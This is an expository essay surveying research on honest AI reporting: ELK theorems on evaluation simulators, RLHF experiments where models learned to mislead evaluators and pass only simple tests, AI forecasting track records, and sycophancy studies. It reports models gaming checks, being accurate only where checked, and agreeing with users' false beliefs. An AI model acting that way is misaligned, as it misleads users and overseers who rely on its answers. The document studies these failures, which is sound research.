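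Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which neither kind of mistake can happen. The AI's observations must single out the true answer with probability 1, a condition that linesmen who are 99% accurate would not meet. The AI must also be capable enough. For this condition, Friedl and colleagues rely on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent which performs almost perfectly under every change to its environment must have an almost correct model of it. The correct model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so a model close enough to it gives that answer a probability above one half. The agent's best guess is then the truth, and the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

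This result holds for almost all environments with one decision and one score, provided that the best way to answer changes if the environment changes enough, and that the answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the score. An AI that only judges programs could satisfy the second condition, but an AI whose answers change what happens in the vault, and is then scored on the outcome, would not.

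The theorem seems encouraging because it means that developers who want honesty from a very capable AI can reward true answers instead. To do this, they need to know which answers are true, but not what the AI believes.

### What marking can and cannot guarantee

Theorem 5.1 covers markers who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, for some training question, the AI's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different answer most likely to be the marker's verdict. The loop that stops too early is a learnable mistake, unlike the random slips. If the marker makes learnable mistakes and the environment meets the conditions that Theorem 4.1 also needs, every agent that earns the best possible training score will give the marker's answer in place of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the marker need not be human.

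The guarantee applies to agents that maximise their score, and developers can change how that score is calculated. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested ways to cope with bad labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and use an AI critic to point out where that confidence is misplaced. They could also find and recheck the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. In the example with 80 programs, removing the two bad labels restores the tie at 78 each. A penalty that took three points from simulators would put the truthful reporter ahead, by 78 to 77, even with the bad labels left in. Nobody has yet found a penalty that is sure to fall on simulators, but if one existed, a few bad labels would not ruin it.

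Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result, and it applies even if the marker is perfect throughout training. It has four assumptions:

- The training score rewards agreement with the marker's best guess.
- The marker makes no mistakes in any of the situations used for training.
- The marker does make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

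Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In the proof, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and giving the marker's answer. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour wherever the marker is wrong. An agent with the second goal performs optimally in training, so a method that could produce any optimal agent could produce this one.

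Once we assume indifference, there is little left to prove. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the assumption that a solution would have to break. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say more broadly that it rules out certainty for any feedback-based training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But training can depend only on behaviour and still not be indifferent. Gradient descent reaches some networks more easily than others that behave identically in training, and it may well favour translators or simulators. The theorem applies as long as the developers do not know which it favours.

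The theorem also shows only that training "may" produce a simulator, without giving a probability. A method could produce honest agents 99 times in 100 without contradicting it. The vault's owner would still have to find out whether this particular agent was honest, and the training record would not help.

Friedl and colleagues make assumptions that favour the developers. The AI and the humans share one set of variables and a language in which each question clearly asks for the value of a single variable. The AI is never wrong about what it observes, and it replies with its best guess. The theorems therefore leave out the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the human's, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a central difficulty. The danger of a simulator remains even without that mismatch.

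### A reporter that reasons for itself

Friedl and colleagues describe the simulator as an agent that has learned the wrong goal, which makes it sound like the mechanic who agrees with customers because it is quicker. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post written for readers of the 2021 report, argues that this misunderstands the SmartVault. The human simulator's fault is structural. It works out the answers itself, from the same video and actions a person would use, without ever consulting the predictor or trying to look good to anyone.

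The post supports this with a simpler case. Suppose developers train an AI, without any predictor, on questions that people have answered perfectly. The AI is more likely to learn to work out the answers than to predict what people would answer, because predicting people's answers requires the same reasoning plus an extra step. But it will fail on questions far beyond human ability, since its training never taught it how to answer them. Rewarding it for sincerity would not help. In the SmartVault, the predictor has the missing knowledge, but using that knowledge may require a very complicated translation, and a reporter can do perfectly well in training without learning that translation.

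This fits Christiano and colleagues' description of the simulator as a calculation rather than a motive. It also complicates the word "honest", because a reporter that reasons for itself could give its own best judgement while the predictor attached to it has information that contradicts the answer. Friedl and colleagues treat the AI as one agent with one model of the world, so their definition of honesty doesn't cover a reporter that is unaware of what the predictor has computed.

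The objection is weaker if the marks contain learnable mistakes. A reporter that reasoned well for itself would lose two points on the 80 programs, and one that predicted the engineer would not. The post accepts that the more human bias shows in the training data, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict people. The two faults also look alike to the owner, because both produce the answer about the diamond that a person would have reached from the video. But the remedies differ. Better incentives might fix a reporter that aims to please, but a reporter that never uses the predictor needs a different connection to it.

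### Ways round the theorems

The most direct way to escape Theorem 5.2 is to make training depend on more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving the AI feedback based on its internal workings, which would require someone to read them reliably, as researchers have tried to do with probes. For questions that later events settle, developers could also mark the AI's answers against those events instead of using a person's opinion.

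Friedl and colleagues explain why economists' long-standing methods for rewarding honest forecasts do not solve this problem. A scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for a forecaster who expects someone to compare the forecast with the outcome. But the vault's owner wants honest answers even when nobody will check them, so training has to produce an AI that stays honest without the reward.

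*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another method, which trains a language model on marking of many different qualities, states the quality each time, and then asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among its prize entries and objected that the model may learn how marks of each stated quality are produced. No real process ever produced marks of ideal quality, so the model could respond to that label in almost any way, including by simulating an evaluator only a little better than the best one in training.

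*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that builds the distinction into the AI's language. One form of sentence states that something is so, and another states that somebody said it. A question in the second form would reveal only what a human would say. The AI must also write out the hidden causes behind its predictions, and training penalises explanations that do not help it predict. The paper presents this as a partial answer, limited to knowledge that the AI can put into words. If a predictor thought of the vault in terms no human has named, the owner still could not get at that knowledge.

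The Alignment Research Center has moved from training reporters to explaining predictors. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding out what normally makes the predictor expect a diamond on camera, then checking whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. Normally the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there and stays put. If the predictor expects to see one for some other reason, the owner has grounds to reject the plan, even without understanding that reason. This approach would avoid having to translate everything the predictor knows, but it needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which the center did not yet have.

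In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the center's returning executive director accepts that no arrangement of behavioural training can penalise a model that behaves well only to avoid penalties. The center now hopes to explain how trained networks work in enough detail to predict when they will stop telling the truth. This can succeed only if explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it, a condition the director thinks is less likely than not to hold. The director estimates that the center has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and a significant chance of learning within a year if the approach has failed.

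## Predictions and repairs: records that events can check

The owner of the SmartVault cannot settle a question about the diamond by waiting, because the camera may keep showing a diamond whatever has happened to the real one. Many other questions have answers that anyone can eventually see. For example, people in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check an expert's prediction of a solar eclipse without learning any astronomy.

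Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to show how a novice can check an expert's track record, even though doing so seems to require reliable opinions about the field, which a novice lacks. The expert's prediction is esoteric when it is made, but it becomes exoteric by the time of the eclipse, when the novice can see whether it was right.

Repairs usually give a result sooner than predictions do. An untrained person cannot say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but can watch someone try a repair and feel whether cold air comes out. Goldman adds that the machine should start working again sooner than broken ones that are left alone. This comparison matters even more with illnesses, since most colds clear up whatever the doctor prescribes.

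Someone who keeps getting such answers right probably has a way of finding them that the novice lacks, and the novice can infer this without understanding the method. Goldman thinks such a track record may be a novice's best evidence. A degree or a colleague's recommendation still leaves the novice to judge whether the university or the colleague is reliable. A good record can stop that regress, because novices who have verified a few experts directly have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

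A lucky guesser could also build a record, but luck becomes implausible when there are many possible answers. Someone who flips a coin to answer 20 yes/no questions gets them all right about once in a million attempts. Goldman's doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, so even one right choice is unlikely to be a lucky guess. The real odds are less extreme, since only a few medicines are plausible for any ailment and several of them may work.

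Questions with many possible answers are hard for a simulator too. The simulator has no belief to repeat when a patient has no idea which medicine to take, and any idea the patient does have is usually wrong. But if the ailment is a headache and the patient already expects to hear "aspirin", the patient learns little about the doctor from a cure.

Goldman admits that novices can seldom get an expert's track record. A juror who hears two expert witnesses disagree can't look up how often each has been right.

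### Who marks the record

A record's value depends on who or what marks the answers. Suppose a novice answers yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time and an expert 95%, with independent errors. A simulator gives the novice's answers, so it is also right 70% of the time. Events settle 20 questions, and a source was right on 19.

The one miss could fall on any of the 20 questions, so the probability of this record is:

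- for the expert, 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.377
- for the simulator, 20 × 0.70¹⁹ × 0.30, or about 0.0068

The likelihood ratio is about 55. A novice who began with even odds should now be about 98% confident that the source is the expert. One who thought simulators ten times as common as experts should be about 85% confident.

Each right answer multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, while each wrong one divides them by 6. With 18 right answers the ratio falls to about 7, and with 17 the record slightly favours the simulator.

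Now suppose the novice is impatient and marks the same answers by personal opinion. The simulator gets 20 out of 20. The expert gets a mark when both the expert and the novice are right, which has probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, or when both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, which has probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The total is 0.68, so the expert can expect 13.6 marks out of 20.

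| Who gives the marks | Expert's expected score out of 20 | Simulator's expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 19 | 14 |
| The novice's own opinion | about 14 | 20 |

More expertise would hardly help. An expert who was never wrong would still score only 14 by the novice's marks.

The ratio of 55 also depends on the simulator copying the novice's first opinion. A simulator that predicts what the novice would conclude from the visible evidence might be right 90% of the time. Against that simulator, 19 right answers out of 20 favour the expert by only about 1.4 to 1. The expert would need about 228 right answers out of 240 to reach 55 to 1 again.

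### Rewarding approval

Developers commonly train language models on ratings that people give before events can check the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

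Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they had reliable answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for judging correctly. Wen and colleagues compared the groups' verdicts on the model's answers to the same 250 questions per task before and after RLHF.

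After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the model was hardly more correct. The evaluators also got worse at judging it:

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model made for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
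| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators who flipped a coin after training would have made fewer mistakes.

The programs show how this could happen. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests. Before this training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

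Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about markers who make learnable mistakes describes the same danger in general terms.

This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a large part of the findings. In the passage task, the model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which was usually too little to answer from, and the reward model received none of it. Neither could check an answer, so the model could earn more reward mainly by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this in one of the passage experiments, the model's accuracy rose along with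 its reward.

The original team replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that people in a hurry do not check long passages either. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Nor did they retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about training in which the evaluator cannot see the truth, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

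### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS*, is to have people rate advice only after they have seen what came of it. A customer who asks a shopping chatbot about televisions and rates it right after the conversation is judging by what they expect from the television, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation.

Immediate and later ratings both measure the benefit to the customer. An immediate rating averages that benefit over the outcomes the customer thinks possible after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising the customer's hopes. A later rating depends on how the purchase actually turned out.

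Letting thousands of people make bad purchases to train a chatbot would be costly and hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore had another language model play the customer, decide what to buy, learn whether the product met the customer's requirement, and give a rating. The simulation can be wrong about the world, but the chatbot's claims do not affect the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them.

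They then tested the results on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which products had it. Participants rated the chatbot straight after deciding, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
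|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers could not tell the chatbots apart by how satisfied they felt at first. With the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

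Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they could not mark a chatbot down for wrongly putting them off a purchase. If it falsely told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would leave without one and never learn of the mistake. A driver whom a mechanic talks out of a necessary repair can discover the mistake, because the squeal comes back.

A simulator also needs access to the facts to produce a reliable outcome. In the shopping task, a table recorded which features each product had. In the SmartVault, a simulated outcome might be just another video of a diamond on a pedestal, which could appear even if the diamond were gone. Liang and colleagues note that their method may need to change for decisions whose consequences unfold over several stages.

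### Learning whom to ask

Most people go back to whichever adviser was right last time rather than keep a scored record of each adviser's answers. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, built a model to see whether this habit is enough. They based each simulated agent on one of 376 Americans who had each judged how likely 1,200 general-knowledge claims were to be true.

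Every agent starts with an urn that holds one ticket for each agent, including itself. In each round, the agent picks a claim, draws a ticket and looks up the answer of the adviser named on it. The agent then learns whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is true, and the agent gave it a probability of 60% and the adviser 90%. Their squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.1² = 0.01. The adviser was closer, so the agent adds another ticket with the adviser's name. If the adviser had done no better, the agent would have added a ticket with its own name.

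Over as many as 1,000 rounds, the agents came to consult the more accurate people more often, though none of them reasoned about anyone's reliability. They learned faster when they all drew from one shared urn, which works like a public reputation.

The model makes this easy by revealing the truth after every question. An agent that judged answers by its own opinion would always find its own answer the best, so it would add only tickets with its own name. The rule also counts only who was closer, not by how much, so an adviser who is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrously wrong could collect a lot of tickets.

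Even perfect records can mislead people who start using them too early. Huang found this in *Track Records* with another model, in which agents estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every agent tosses the coin, revises its estimate, and predicts the next toss. Some agents make larger errors than others when they revise. All agents can see how well the others have predicted so far.

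In one version, the agents learn only from their own tosses, and the agents with the best records are increasingly the ones with the most accurate estimates. In another, most agents also move their estimates towards those of the agents with the best records. This lowers average accuracy, even though it ought to help the weaker agents, and makes an agent's standing with the others a much poorer guide to its accuracy.

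Luck can make a short record misleading. The 70% simulator in the example gets its first five answers right about one time in six, so a perfect record at that point favours the expert by less than 5 to 1. In Huang's model, agents who were lucky early attract followers, and the followers' estimates move closer together. After that, longer records hardly help, because agents with nearly the same estimate make nearly the same predictions.

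The accuracy of Huang's agents improved greatly when they waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and improved less when half of them chose advisers at random. Huang contrasts these results with a more hopeful model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents change their habits slowly and so have time to find out who is reliable.

This makes Goldman's suggestion about recommendations riskier than it sounds. If a novice trusts someone because other experts respect them, the novice and those experts may all be relying on the same few early successes.

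### The forecasting records of AI systems

AI systems now have long records on questions that events have settled. By July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Models tested on ForecastBench give probabilities for events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have learned the outcomes in training, as Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, points out. However, the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

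The forecasting platform Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, with professionals and AI systems answering the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, professionals took the top four places. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places that August in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public.

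This is good evidence of expertise by Goldman's standard, since the systems answered before the events that determined their scores. But a forecaster can also be accurate by repeating what other people think. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and on these the forecasters may see a recent market price, which is roughly the probability the crowd assigns to the event.

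Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for making 527 comparisons, though the leading AI system and the median superforecaster came close. The forecasters had seen a price from ten days earlier, which was slightly less accurate. Even so, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than that older price would have.

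ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the price. They scored about 52 without it and about 68 with it, on a scale where always answering "50%" scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove that the forecaster copied it, since good forecasters will often agree.

A source that copies the market resembles Max, who gets his mathematics from a famous friend. Such a source is still useful to a novice, because the crowd usually knows more than the novice. A source that copied the novice would have a much worse record. But a market copier's success on questions with a market price gives no reason to trust it on questions without one.

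### Questions that events never settle

Goldman's novice uses an expert's past answers to judge the expert's method, and the method to judge the next answer. This works well for eclipses, because the calculation that predicts next year's eclipse also predicts the one in 2130. The inference is riskier if the next question needs a different method, and events don't settle a random sample of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that the questions settled so far were mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

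Policymakers often need to answer conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. If the party loses, nobody can check the answer. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts Alexander consulted thought that the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions in November 2026.

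Causal questions are harder still. A crash after the party's victory would not show that the victory caused it, since a weak economy might have caused both. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can score causal predictions that they could never check in the real world. They then have to assume that a system's relative skill at the different kinds of question is similar in the game and in the real world.

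A good record in one subject may not carry over to another, even if events can settle the questions there too. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

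A source might be accurate only where it expects someone to check. For example, a mechanic might diagnose brakes carefully because the squeal will return if he is wrong. But when the driver asks whether a cheaper oil will shorten the engine's life, the mechanic might say whatever the driver already thinks, because the driver will probably sell the car before finding out. His record on brakes would be as good as that of a mechanic who is truthful about everything.

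With the earlier numbers, both mechanics correctly answer 95% of the questions that events settle, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the record grows. On the other questions, the truthful mechanic is right 95% of the time and the selective one is right 70% of the time. The selective mechanic is never right on the 30% of these questions that the driver has wrong.

A source does not have to plan this. Wen and colleagues rewarded their model only for passing simple tests, so it learned to pass them, and nothing in its training corrected what its programs did in harder cases. If developers grade an AI system only on questions that events settle, it could likewise learn any way of answering the rest.

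Liang and colleagues found some evidence that honesty learned on one subject can carry over to others. They trained a chatbot only on shopping conversations, using ratings given after the outcome, and it did better on general tests of false statements and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user rather than be accurate. Its average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50. But researchers already had the answers to these tests, so the result doesn't show that honesty would also carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

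A novice can do better by hiding which answers will be checked. Suppose the driver's sister plans to take old engines apart and can check 20 answers that the mechanic thought nobody would ever check. The truthful mechanic should get about 19 of them right and the selective one about 14, so a score of 19 would again favour the truthful mechanic by about 55 to 1.

This resembles the blind tests of Clever Hans, except that the questioner hides the fact that an answer can be checked instead of hiding the answer. The method fails if the source can guess which questions can be checked. It also cannot sample questions that no evidence will ever settle, such as how the economy would have done under the party that lost. For those, the novice has to assume that the source answers as it did when someone could check.

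## Chatbots that agree with the user

A mechanic who is careful only about faults that customers will bring back to him has a reason, and a driver who knew it could allow for it. Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, an expert's interests and biases, lets a novice do the same. If a novice has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice may trust the rival more. Bias can affect even a sincere opinion, for example when an expert witness has a reputation to protect among the defence lawyers who regularly hire them.

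Among the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors. This gap is a reason to give less weight to a company's study that favours its own drug, and to find one with an unfavourable conclusion unusually persuasive. It does not prove that anyone distorted the results, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising.

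For a chatbot, the matching question is what its developers rewarded in training. If they rewarded answers that users liked, and users like to hear that they are right, the chatbot may become sycophantic. Its bias then changes with the user, so it is harder to allow for than a drug company's bias toward its own drugs.

Asking a second chatbot may not help either. Goldman worried more about shared biases than personal ones, because when a whole field shares a bias, the other experts a novice turns to will confirm the biased opinion. Competing chatbots may also share biases, because their developers train them in broadly similar ways.

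### How training can reward agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. RLHF trains a model to earn high predicted ratings from people. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

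As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief that the model would agree with 20% of the time before this training. If the multiplier is 4 for answers that agree and 1 for answers that correct the user, agreement rises to (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1), or 50%. Doubling *β* squares the multipliers, so 4 becomes 16 and agreement rises to 80%. If corrections had the larger multiplier, training would make agreement rarer. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, training would not make it start agreeing.

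To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions, added a user's false belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled many answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on these questions and less common on the others.

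They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person asking a question also rates the answers, because that person will often share the misconception. The impatient novice described earlier had this problem, marking an expert's answers by personal opinion and giving the simulator full marks.

Human raters only mildly prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of ratings that researchers use for training. In one set, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. That gap of 10.6 percentage points was the largest of the three, and the smallest was 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals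 or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in one set and slightly disfavoured it in another.

A novice who learns that developers trained a chatbot on human ratings has a reason to be suspicious, but a less definite one than someone who learns who sponsored a drug trial. Training may have rewarded agreeing with the user on some questions and correcting the user on others, and the novice cannot tell which kind they have asked.

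### Surer, but no closer to the truth

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people even if it says only true things, because it can choose which truths to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this affects a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

Let *p*(*h*) be the probability the user currently gives to a hypothesis *h*. The argument has four steps:

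1. The user picks a hypothesis *h*\* to mention, choosing each one with the probability they give it, and the chatbot replies with an example *d* that it draws from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if *h*\* were true.
2. The user applies Bayes' rule, so the new probability of *h* is *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*). The denominator *p*(*d*) is the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′) over every hypothesis *h*′ the user considers.
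3. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have mentioned, the chatbot produces *d* with a probability equal to the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\*). This is the same sum, *p*(*d*).
4. To find the average new probability of *h*, multiply the result of step 2 by *p*(*d*) and add up over all examples. The two *p*(*d*) terms cancel, leaving the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*), which is just *p*(*h*).

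On average, then, the user's beliefs are the same after the conversation as before it. The calculation doesn't use the true state of the world, so the truth could not have shifted them.

A chatbot that agrees with each user can make them all more certain without changing their average belief. For example, 100 drivers whose cars make the same noise might each think there is a 60% chance that the brake pads are to blame and a 40% chance that a wheel bearing is. About 60 of them mention the pads to the chatbot, and about 40 mention the bearing. The chatbot gives the first group case after case of worn pads and the second group case after case of bad bearings. After enough cases, about 60 drivers are almost certain it's the pads and about 40 are almost certain it's the bearing, so the average probability for the pads is still about 60%. If the chatbot had drawn its cases from cars that had made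 this noise, all 100 drivers would have moved towards the actual fault.

The drivers' only mistake is about where the cases come from. They aren't being vain or engaging in wishful thinking. A driver who knew that the chatbot was matching its cases to his guess would assign them a likelihood ratio of 1 and learn nothing from them, since it would have offered the same ones whatever was wrong with the car.

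Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a well-known puzzle. They recruited 557 people, showed them the numbers 2-4-6, and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for each of five groups:

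| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12 from a chatbot whose example fits the guess, or 2-8-14 from one whose example doesn't. Both sequences follow the true rule.

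The groups' confidence changed in nearly the opposite order. On a scale of 0 to 100, it fell by an average of 56.8 points with random sequences and 20.6 with sequences that broke the guess. It rose by 9.5 points with sequences that fitted the guess and 5.4 with the default chatbot. About 94% of the people who used the default chatbot finished with the wrong rule, but on average that group grew more confident.

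The difference between people shown sequences that fit their guesses (8.4%) and people shown sequences that contradicted them (14.1%) could be chance. The gap between the random-sequence group and the default-chatbot group is too large to be chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating. A number puzzle has low stakes, and in ordinary use a person can ask for a counterexample. Still, the default chatbot was not told to confirm anyone's guess, and its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to.

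### Trust as a guide

A novice might hope to notice all this from the conversation, because an adviser who agrees with everything might start to seem untrustworthy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared how reliable a chatbot was with what people thought of it. Naveed and Fain made four personas of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They told the objective persona to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even when this made it less accurate. The baseline had no special instructions.

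All four personas scored between 53% and 54.3% on ordinary test questions, so the instructions had not changed what the model knew. The personas then answered questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%.

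Next, 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective persona's average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. People also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly, though one of these had given up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

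In this experiment, a feeling of trust was slightly misleading evidence. Participants trusted the baseline more than the more accurate objective persona, so the likelihood ratio for trust, comparing the objective persona with the baseline, was below 1. A loss of confidence in their own opinion was better evidence. It occurred in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, a ratio of nearly 4. But it also occurred in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic persona, so the ratio is only about 1.4 when the objective persona is compared with that one.

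Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and trust in policy discussions, where there was no agreed right answer. Nobody knowingly chose a less accurate adviser. The instructions also changed the personas' tone, so people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. A more polite truthful expert might have earned more trust. But a simulator can be polite too, so politeness won't help a novice tell the two apart.

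### One question, two stated beliefs

Naveed and Fain also took a measurement that does not depend on anyone's impression. They gave each persona 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling the two sides of one quarrel, and counted how often the persona told both narrators that they were not at fault. The hard-sycophantic persona did this for 63% of the pairs, the baseline for 25% and the objective persona for 19%. Some of the 19% may be quarrels in which neither side was to blame.

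The same idea works for almost any question. A novice asks the question in two separate conversations, claiming to believe one answer in the first and the opposite answer in the second. The true answer *t*(*q*) is the same in both conversations, so if the source agrees both times, at least one of its answers is wrong. The novice does not have to know which, so the test needs no answer key, unlike Pfungst's blind tests of Clever Hans, in which someone had to check the number on the card afterwards.

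Asking the same question in two conversations, while claiming opposite beliefs, can also work quickly. An expert who answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors and regardless of the claimed belief, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905. A belief-reading simulator that repeats the claimed belief 99% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. Matching answers to one question therefore favor the expert by a likelihood ratio of about 46. In the earlier example, reaching a ratio of 55 took 20 answers that had been checked against events, though the simulator there followed the novice's real opinion, which was often right.

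Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this test into a score. They measure how often a model gives a chosen answer after a prompt that leans towards it, such as "I think maybe it's A", and how often it gives the same answer after a prompt that leans away from it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the first proportion to the second. It is 0 if the user's leaning makes no difference, about 0.3 if the model gives the answer twice as often when the user favours it, and 1 if ten times as often.

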